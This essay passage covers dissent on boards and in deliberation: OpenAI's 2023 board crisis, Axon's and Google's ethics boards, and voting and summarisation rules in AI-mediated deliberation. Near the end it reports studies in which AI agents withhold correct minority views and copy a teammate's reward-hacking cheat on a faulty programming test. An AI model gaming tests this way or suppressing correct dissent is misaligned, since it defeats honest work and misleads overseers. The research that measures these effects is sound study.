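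Sutskever was one of the signers. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported, and he had publicly apologised for his part in the firing. Altman and Brockman were no longer directors, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the four votes, and at first they were prepared to find out whether employees would really quit. They also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. But Sutskever had been the only one of them who worked at the company, and although he had collected the evidence, he now publicly wanted Altman back. In Asch's experiments, where much less was at stake, subjects gave in more often after a partner joined the majority than after one left for an appointment.

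Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on, joined by two new directors. In return for the three departures, Altman did not immediately rejoin the board, and a law firm investigated what had happened. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. He then regained his seat. Sutskever left the company that May.

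Rosie Campbell, the safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in late 2024, testified that she had worried at the time that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo remained on the board. He could still ask awkward questions, but he could no longer win a vote on the subject without persuading newcomers.

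### Why almost everyone signed

The letter gained about 200 signatures in a day. A cascade could produce that growth, but so could people waking up and reading a letter they already agreed with. Finding out whether employees were following each other would require knowing when each person signed and what the late signers privately thought.

Many employees wanted Altman back. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, describes people who signed the open letter although they could lose their work visas if they had to quit, and treats this as a sign of loyalty. It is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems, because Microsoft had offered everyone a job and people who expected the board to give way did not expect to have to leave. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays reports that staff disliked the idea of working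 for Microsoft, which they thought was bureaucratic.

Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had recently been valued at $86 billion, and they would soon be able to sell some of their shares. Toner mentioned the share sale as one motive, along with people's attachment to their teams and work.

Campbell gave another reason. She testified that she had supported Altman's return because she understood it to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to an account quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. Sutskever gave a similar reason for signing too, telling the court he had felt that OpenAI would otherwise "be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

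This fear could spread without anyone worrying about disapproval or doubting their own judgement. Each new signature was another threat to leave, which made a collapse more likely and gave the next person more reason to sign. Similarly, in a bank run, a depositor who thinks the bank is sound will still withdraw their savings once enough others do.

Some employees may have signed the letter out of fear. Toner said that employees had seen Altman retaliate against critics, though he might well dispute this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, did not sign and said there was pressure to do so, according to thezvi. He agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. By the last count, only about 45 employees had not signed, few enough for a manager to remember who they were.

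Two secret ballots, one assuming that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and one assuming that it would survive, would have helped separate these motives.

| Main reason for signing | Vote if the company would collapse without Altman | Vote if it would survive without him |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in Altman | For his return | For his return |
| Fear for the company or for one's shares | For his return | Either way |
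| Fear of Altman or of colleagues | Either way | Probably against |

Nobody held such ballots. Campbell and Sutskever testified more than two years later, after leaving the company, and both had reason to play down their past support for Altman, whom they had come to criticise. Even so, both signed a letter that helped to restore him despite having serious concerns about OpenAI's direction or leadership, and they were probably not the only ones. The 94% signing rate therefore doesn't show that 94% thought the board was wrong about Altman. Fear of a collapse seems the best single explanation for the near-unanimity, though much of the early momentum seems to have come from sincere support.

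### Axon and Google

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that had some influence but no power to make decisions. The company kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. The board's members later cited both decisions as evidence that they had made a difference.

In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. He made the announcement less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, and had not consulted the board about this use. Nine members resigned, including Miles Brundage, who would resign from OpenAI two years later. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*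 (2022), they wrote that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that they could not abide this.

If the board had 12 members, as The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the trial. Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*, counts 13 members. Members who disagreed about the drone could still agree that Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

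Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). The resignations probably achieved more than another vote against the project would have. In January 2023 the former members published a report that recommended safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force. But by 2023 Axon was exploring Taser drones again and had bought a drone manufacturer.

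Axon also replaced the ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives, which advises on a limited number of products each year. The Markup found that the old board's reports had apparently disappeared from the company's website. In December 2025, Axon began testing facial recognition on police cameras in Edmonton, Canada, with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, could only object from outside. Sentinel Colorado reported that he wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations of the technology. As chair, he might have been able to ask for them before the test began.

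In March 2019, Google named eight outsiders to an AI advisory council in a post by Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. By 1 April, almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others had signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). They objected mainly to James's statements about transgender people and immigrants. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had given any advice.

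The members had planned four meetings that year (MercoPress, 2019). Another member, Joanna Bryson, recalls in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that they were to spend a whole day at the first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition (Bryson, 2019). If only Acquisti had left, seven people would have remained to do this. The protest ended the council, and with it any chance for James or her critics on the council to object to Google's plans. The employees who had protested could still speak out, and had just shown that the company would respond to them.

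Axon's board members could point to four years of work, a recorded vote and a specific broken promise, so the public could see why they left and what they wanted instead. An adviser who leaves before the first meeting has no such record. In both cases, though, the company decided what would replace the board.

### What happens to directors who object

China has unusually good data on directors' dissent because its stock exchanges require listed companies to disclose how individual independent directors vote and why. In a 2016 study of records from 2004 to 2012, Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao compared directors who had voted on the same proposals. Those with more at stake in their future careers were more likely to dissent. Dissenters eventually gained more outside directorships and were less likely to face sanctions from regulators. Shareholders, lenders and regulators also reacted to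 the disclosures.

In another 2016 study of Chinese companies, Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found that independent directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. They were also more likely to dissent in the last 60 days before they or the chair departed. Directors apparently felt freer when they owed less to the chair or had less of their term left to lose. But trouble at a company may cause both departures and dissent, so gratitude or fear may not explain the whole pattern.

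American evidence is less encouraging. Companies listed in the United States must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement, and Cassandra Marshall found in a 2010 working paper that directors who left after public disputes tended to lose seats on other boards. The two countries' results may not conflict, because a director who resigns in public not only shows independence, as one who votes against a proposal and stays does, but also embarrasses colleagues who might otherwise have recommended them. Neither result is much help in predicting what would happen to a critic on the board of an AI company, where a few investors and executives know most of the people who might offer another seat.

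### Do three women make a critical mass?

Much of the evidence on being a visible minority in a boardroom comes from boards with a single woman. Alison Konrad, Vicki Kramer and Sumru Erkut interviewed 50 women directors of large American companies, along with some chief executives and company secretaries. In a 2008 article, they concluded that a lone woman was often ignored or treated as a representative of all women, that two women were better off, and that with three, which they called a critical mass, being a woman was no longer remarkable.

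The interviews describe persuasively how it feels to be the only woman on a board, but they cannot show that three is a threshold. Companies that appoint three women may already be more open to argument. Most of the directors had also served on boards of roughly similar size, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of having three women from the effect of their share of the seats, which is much larger on a board of seven than on a board of 15.

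Schwartz-Ziv tested the idea in a 2017 article using minutes from Israeli boards. She reported that boards with at least three men and three women present were about twice as likely as other boards to ask for more information and to take an initiative. The minutes are better evidence because they record what directors did, but again the companies did not assign women to boards at random.

Women directors don't necessarily form a dissenting minority. Three women may disagree with each other about every safety decision, and the only objector may be a man. The research on women directors therefore supports appointing enough people that nobody stands out for who they are, but it doesn't establish that three dissenters are enough.

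### Official doubters

A board with no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan. Assigning the role should make it safer to object and guarantee that the board hears an objection.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that faced a genuine dissenter with groups that faced one of three kinds of devil's advocate. The groups knew that the first kind believed the position and that the second did not, but they did not know what the third believed. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three. Assigning the role seems to have weakened the effect, even when the advocate believed the position. People may not re-examine their views in response to someone who would have argued the same position whatever they believed.

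The experiment used short-lived groups and compared devil's advocates with real dissenters, whom a board may not have. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues reached a compatible result in 2002. When groups looked for information before an investment decision, real disagreement among members made them less biased towards their first preference, while a devil's advocate reduced this bias less. A devil's advocate is still better than no dissent, but it would be a mistake to let a genuine critic leave and have the remaining members take turns in the role.

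It can be a mistake to make a genuine critic the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the White House and State Department in the 1960s, saw this happen to George Ball, a senior official who opposed the war in Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (The Atlantic, 1968), Thomson wrote that once Ball began to express doubts, he was "warmly institutionalized" as the government's devil's advocate. Colleagues periodically asked him to state his case. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had heard the opposing view, and the escalation continued.

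Ball meant his objections. He later wrote that President Johnson called him the "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided, and he resented historians who took the label literally. Thomson's account comes from one disappointed insider, and Johnson may have listened to Ball and simply disagreed. But the account describes a real danger for a board's designated safety expert. If everyone knows in advance that this person will object, they learn nothing from the objection about how bad the present plan is.

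Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for a later one. A director who uses this reasoning at every meeting will never object to anything.

### Terms, allies, opinions and staff

Fixed terms address the problem that Ma and Khanna found. If directors serve a single term of, say, six years that management can't shorten, they don't have to worry about being reappointed. The drawback is that the board must keep a lazy or ill-informed member for six years. Fixed terms don't help if the chief executive picks the successors, so who makes the appointments matters just as much. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses some of the directors. Secure terms would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, because no rule forced its members out.

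Appointing critics in pairs would give each an ally, which made a large difference in Asch's experiments and may have helped Roper's jurors. Their terms should end in different years, so that one remains to work with the other's replacement. However, people chosen because they are critics can acquire Ball's label from the first day. It would be better to choose two people with relevant knowledge and no ties to management, and accept that they will sometimes agree with management.

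Published minority opinions preserve an objection after its writer leaves. Meta's Oversight Board includes minority views in its rulings without naming the members who held them, which protects those members but makes it harder to hold them to what they said. On an AI company's board, a published dissent might reveal a security weakness or a trade secret, so parts of it would have to stay confidential, perhaps with a regulator holding the full text. Axon's experience suggests keeping the public version somewhere other than the company's website. Members who expect to publish may also start writing for the public before they have tried to persuade their colleagues.

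Independent staff would probably have helped OpenAI's directors most. By Toner's account, the directors could not tell how well the company's safety processes were working because their main source was Altman, whom they had stopped trusting. Two or three analysts who answered only to the board could have read the test results and talked to the people who ran the tests. They might have found that Altman was right about some disputed points, and could have given the board evidence to show employees on the day of the vote. Staff are useful to advisory panels too, but only if the company has to give them access.

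Outside auditors can do some of the same work. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, both to "monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord they signed in September. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

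For a dissenting director, the board committee may be the most useful of these commitments. An internal team that reports to management can suffer the same losses as any other safety team, and a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it the next year. If the auditor reports directly to the committee, and only the committee can replace it, a director who doubts what management says will have someone else to ask. But the auditor will depend on employees who feel free to answer its questions, and OpenAI's staff may not feel free to do so after the dismissals of October 2026.

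## Minority views in public deliberation run with AI

In a public consultation with thousands of participants, someone has to condense what everyone wrote, and organisers can now use a language model to do it. In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system summarises, drafts or selects the statements that organisers put forward for agreement. Dissenters can lose influence in this process even if they don't change their minds, leave or fall silent, because the system may omit their objection.

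### One objection in the Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to help small groups find common ground. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five.

Suppose that four members of a group want to lower the voting age to 16, and the fifth objects that political parties would start campaigning in schools. The discussion goes like this:

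1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group, based on all five paragraphs.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats this to produce several winning statements.
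5. Participants rank these statements themselves and privately criticise the one that comes top.
6. The model writes revised statements that take the criticism into account, and the group ranks those too.

The program counts votes by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Suppose four people support voting at 16 and one objects. They compare a statement that supports the change with one that also bans campaigning in schools, and the objector prefers the ban. If the four supporters split evenly between the statements, the objector's vote gives the ban a 3–2 win. If three of the four prefer the version without the ban, it wins 3–2, however strongly the objector feels. An outvoted dissenter can therefore influence the result, but only when the majority is evenly divided.

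Criticism gives dissenters another chance to influence the group statement. In divided groups, 29% of members were in the minority on average. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it. If so, dissenters who don't criticise the initial statement lose much of the benefit of revision.

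These weights come from converting each text into numbers and measuring where it falls on a line from agreement to disagreement. The method records a statement's position but not its reasons, so a revised statement could move towards the objector by sounding less enthusiastic about votes at 16, without mentioning schools.

One member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as a human mediator and wrote a group statement to compare with the machine's. These mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative, but saw no difference between the two in whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators also had no chance to read criticism and revise their statements. If they had, they might have given the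 minority more weight too.

Opinions converged during the discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. This did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. Across the main experiments, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Participants wrote and rated everything privately, so compliance is an unlikely explanation. But they gave their final ratings right after the session, so some of the changes may not have lasted.

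### Replication and criticism

Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results with a demographically representative UK sample of 200 people, who met online for three weekly sessions. No independent team seems to have repeated the main experiments yet.

Critics have mostly questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections from 2025. Volpe argued that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández pointed out that the designers' choices of target, training data and voting method all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The 2024 article partly anticipates this by noting that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. That is a reasonable use of the machine, but it means high endorsement doesn't show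 that people agree on what to do.

Group size may be a bigger problem. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that in large groups the same method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents among 100 virtual tables, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. This would let people check each stage, but it could scatter a minority. If 50 residents shared an objection and were seated at random, about 60 tables would have no objectors, about 32 would have one, and only eight or nine would have more. Most objectors would have no ally at their table, and their point would still have to survive two more rounds of merging.

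### How the selection rule can decide the outcome

Suppose ten residents discuss traffic in their town. Statement A would close the centre to cars next year. Eight people rate it 7 out of 7, and two dissenters rate it 1. Statement B would make the centre "pleasanter for pedestrians while respecting drivers' needs", and all ten rate it 5. A has the higher average rating, 5.8 to 5.0. B would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, because its lowest rating is 5 and A's is 1. A would win under the Habermas Machine's vote count, because eight of the ten prefer it.

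Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe a family of rules that includes both the average and the lowest rating:

score = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Here u is each person's rating, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, the score is the average. When α is 1, it is the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten ratings multiplied together). As α grows, the score approaches the lowest rating. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when α passes about 0.81.

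The number of dissenters matters as well as the rule:

| Who remains | Average rating of A | Geometric mean of A | Lowest rating of A | B by any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 supporters, 2 dissenters | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 supporters, 1 dissenter | 6.3 | 5.6 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 supporters | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The geometric mean favours B when there are two dissenters, but A if one of them leaves. The rule based on the lowest rating protects even a lone dissenter, though like any rule it cannot protect someone who has left. It also lets one person block any statement by exaggerating how much they dislike it.

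The choice of selection rule may matter less in practice. When Bakker and colleagues compared several rules in an experiment, they found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest level of agreement. Choosing by the average already produced statements that the strongest dissenters liked better than those from other models. Any rule is also limited to the candidate statements available, so if none of them mentions the dissenters' objection, changing the rule will not add it.

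B may win even if it leaves out the dissenters' objection. Suppose the two dissenters oppose closing the centre because disabled patients could no longer reach a clinic there. They might rate B at 5 because it is harmless, but a council that reads B will not learn about the clinic. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) makes the related point that the most widely approved statements can be less relevant. The council might learn more from A with a note explaining why two people rejected it.

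### Polis and Community Notes

Participants in Polis, an online platform used in Taiwan and elsewhere, submit their own statements instead of relying on an AI system to write them. They vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), the software then maps opinions by filling in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement, reducing the results to two dimensions, and grouping people who are close together. Filling in votes this way can make someone who votes only a few times look more moderate than they are, unless the software corrects for it.

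Polis looks for statements that every group tends to support, and calls this group-informed consensus. It estimates the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplies the estimates together:

support in a group = (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

group-informed consensus = support in group 1 × support in group 2 × …

Suppose 100 residents vote on closing the town centre to cars and on running more buses. Polis sorts them into a group of 80 and a group of 20. In the large group, 76 people support the closure and 56 support more buses. In the small group, 2 support the closure and 14 support more buses. Then 16 members of the small group leave. The remaining four are too few to form a group, so the software divides the 84 people who are left by some other difference, into two groups of 42 with two of the dissenters in each. All four still reject the closure and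 want more buses.

| | Close the centre | Run more buses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple approval at the start | 78% | 70% |
| Group-informed consensus at the start | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Group-informed consensus after 16 leave | 0.79 | 0.50 |

While the dissenters have their own group, their opposition lowers the closure's score to 0.13. Once they are split between two larger groups, the closure wins easily, even though nobody changed their mind.

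Polis also uses a measure called representativeness that can reveal dissent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes Polis's definition of it as how much more likely people in a group are to vote a certain way than people outside it. If 18 of the 20 dissenters and 8 of the other 80 people agreed with a statement about the clinic, the dissenters would be about eight times as likely to agree, and Polis could present the statement as typical of their group. After the 16 departures, Polis would have no such group to describe.

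Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to notes that users write to correct or explain posts. Other users rate each note's helpfulness from 0 to 1. The core of the published method predicts a rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

μ is a baseline for all ratings. The program estimates the other numbers from the pattern of ratings, without knowing anyone's politics. It explains as much as it can by viewpoint, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if people who usually disagree both like it. A note generally needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

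Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater's generosity is 0, and 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 while 10% have −1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.4 would get 0.9 from the majority and 0.1 from the minority, for an average of 0.82. A note with a helpfulness of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0 would get 0.75 from everyone, and only this second note would appear, even though its average is lower.

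This protects the smaller of two main sides from having the larger one's notes imposed on it. It doesn't help the smaller side publish notes the larger one dislikes, even accurate ones. A third, much smaller group may get no protection. If its members disagree with both sides about something else, a single viewpoint scale can't represent that disagreement, and the program treats their unusual ratings as noise.

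### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models as summarisers. In its closest look at minorities, 1,000 Americans gave opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. Each participant also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The models then summarised each set of opinions, and a program trained on thousands of human judgements scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's opinion.

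Summaries represented self-described minorities less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whether or not their writers considered them minority views. The average gap in representation for these opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For people picked at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

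These gaps are small but consistent. They probably understate the problem for some dissenters and overstate it for others, because many of the self-described minority were unsure of their opinion rather than opposed to the common one. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority belonged to both. The scoring program's ratings of individual summaries correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48. A low score could mean that a summary either omitted an opinion or softened it. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the objection appears and, if it does, whether the summary keeps its strength and reasons.

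The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minorities extra weight. But its groups had at most five members, so a lone dissenter made up at least a fifth of the group. Dissenters could also reply to the draft. A single dissenter among 1,000 people is easier to overlook, and the people whose opinions the 18 models summarised could not object.

Rewording a dissenter's message can hurt the dissenter even when it preserves the content. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three senior members and one junior. In some groups, an AI system paraphrased the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. These juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine,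 which left the juniors feeling ignored. When the system instead openly posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved. AI may therefore be more useful for adding counterarguments than for relaying a dissenter's messages.

### Who is missing from later rounds

Minority participants may also drop out between rounds. Suppose 70 people support a plan and 30 oppose it. If 10% of the supporters and 40% of the opponents leave before the final vote, 63 supporters and 18 opponents remain. Support rises from 70% to 78%, which could look like persuasion.

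Tessler and colleagues' 2024 article on the Habermas Machine doesn't report whether people in the minority were more likely to leave. Its charts of group agreement include only rounds in which all five members were present before and after. This prevents the error in the example, but the charts can't show what the people who left thought.

In the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the researchers tried to put at least one supporter and one opponent of a policy in every group of three. Even so, opposing views were missing from 16.8% of the groups that discussed live facial recognition and 52.8% of those that discussed funding for public broadcasting. Possible causes include dropout and a shortage of people on one side.

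*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A consultation about AI policy that used such a system could therefore lose part of its minority before it began. People who expect to lose also have less reason to make the effort that deliberation requires. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

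Bakker and colleagues approximated the effect of absence by sometimes secretly leaving out one or two members' opinions when generating a statement. Those members agreed with the result about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, although they thought it was just as well written. Leaving a deliberation early probably reduces a dissenter's agreement with the final statement by at least this much.

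### When the participants are AI agents

Some developers have AI agents discuss a problem together, either to find a better answer or to predict what people would decide. Dissent can disappear in these discussions too. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) lists suppressing correct minority views among the failures of medical agent teams.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separated public from private answers. They gave teams of agents problems they could solve only by pooling clues. Each round, an agent stated an answer to the team and also answered a separate query that it was told nobody else would see. When an agent that had privately disagreed stated the majority's answer, the researchers counted this as withholding, or as internalisation if its new private answer also matched. These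 correspond roughly to compliance and conversion, although a language model's private answer may not reflect anything like a belief.

When almost the whole team is wrong, their model gives the growth of the correct minority from one round to the next as:

growth = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

A correct minority grows if the rate c at which agents withhold disagreement is below γ / (γ + a), where a is the share of withholding agents that also internalise the majority's answer and γ is the net rate at which open disagreement leads agents to the right answer. With a at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, the critical rate is 37.5%. A correct minority of 10% then grows to 11.4% in the next round if agents withhold 20% of the time, and shrinks to 8.2% if they withhold 60% of the time.

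Teams of real language models tested by Mansuri and colleagues behaved broadly as the theoretical model predicts on three of four sets of problems. When agents were told to answer honestly, they withheld their private answers less often and discussion became more useful. Forcing every dissenting agent to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing agents to state their private answer helped only one of the four language models tested this way, because the other three already did so. To improve, teams of those three would need agents that also reconsider when they hear dissent.

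Agents can also agree without influencing each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent the initial answer of a real participant. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The matching agent groups reached full agreement 85.2% of the time when the language model ran in chat mode and 95.6% when it ran in reasoning mode. When Shao hid the agents' messages from each other, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, which suggests that those agents had been following one another. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, so those agents mostly reached the same answer independently, presumably because they were copies of the same model.

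Agreement among copies of the same model is weak evidence that the answer is right. On a reworded puzzle, 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) found that using a different language model for each viewpoint significantly reduced artificial consensus in policy discussions. Different models can still share blind spots. Shao's results are also a good reason not to use simulated groups to estimate how many people would keep dissenting.

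Harmful behaviour can also spread through imitation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

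Most of the agents had not taken a position before they saw the cheat, so their behavior does not show dissenters giving up. They also learned from the cheat how to pass an otherwise impossible test. To measure lost dissent, an experiment would have to let agents report the faulty test first, then show them teammates whose cheats had succeeded, and count how many withdrew their reports. The tipping-point experiments with language models come closer, since those agents had already settled on a convention.

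Vaid found that honest agents could protect others by speaking up. When a record with no labels contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Losing one of two honest agents would therefore lead to more cheating, and losing both would lead to far more. The warnings also contained information about the fault and the rule, so their effect differs from that of Asch's ally, who supported people on a question they could answer for themselves. Timing also mattered, since after a single warning 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

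### Keeping objections in the record

None of these studies tested whether publishing a minority report helps dissenters, but a report would directly address the problem with statement B. The two residents could write a paragraph about the clinic, and the council would receive it with the group's statement. In a large consultation, organisers would need a rule for who gets a report. *Habermolt* mentions research on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. If 100 people were represented by five statements, any group of roughly 20 who agreed could expect one of their own. A group that had shrunk to ten could not, so a lower threshold would be sensible for objections about safety or rights.

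Traceable summaries would link each sentence to the opinions behind it, so readers could check whether a model had invented or weakened a view. A list of the opinions linked to no sentence would be more useful to dissenters, because omissions are hard to spot in a well-written summary. Links can also identify people, especially if only two residents mentioned a clinic, so organisers might have to show the links to an independent checker instead of the public.

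Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that participants could see the machine's predictions of their preferences and correct the mistakes. Organisers should also ask participants whether a statement describes their view accurately, separately from whether they can accept it. The dissenters in the traffic example could then give B a 5 for acceptability and a 1 for accuracy. Organisers would have to report the minority's answers separately, because an average would again hide them.

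All three remedies help only people who are still taking part, so tracking dropout by opinion should come first. It also takes little extra work. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their positions before the discussion, and an organiser who collects the same information needs only to count how many people on each side remain after every round. If 10% of supporters and 40% of opponents have left, the organiser can ask the missing opponents why, invite them back, and publish the original split of opinion beside the final one.
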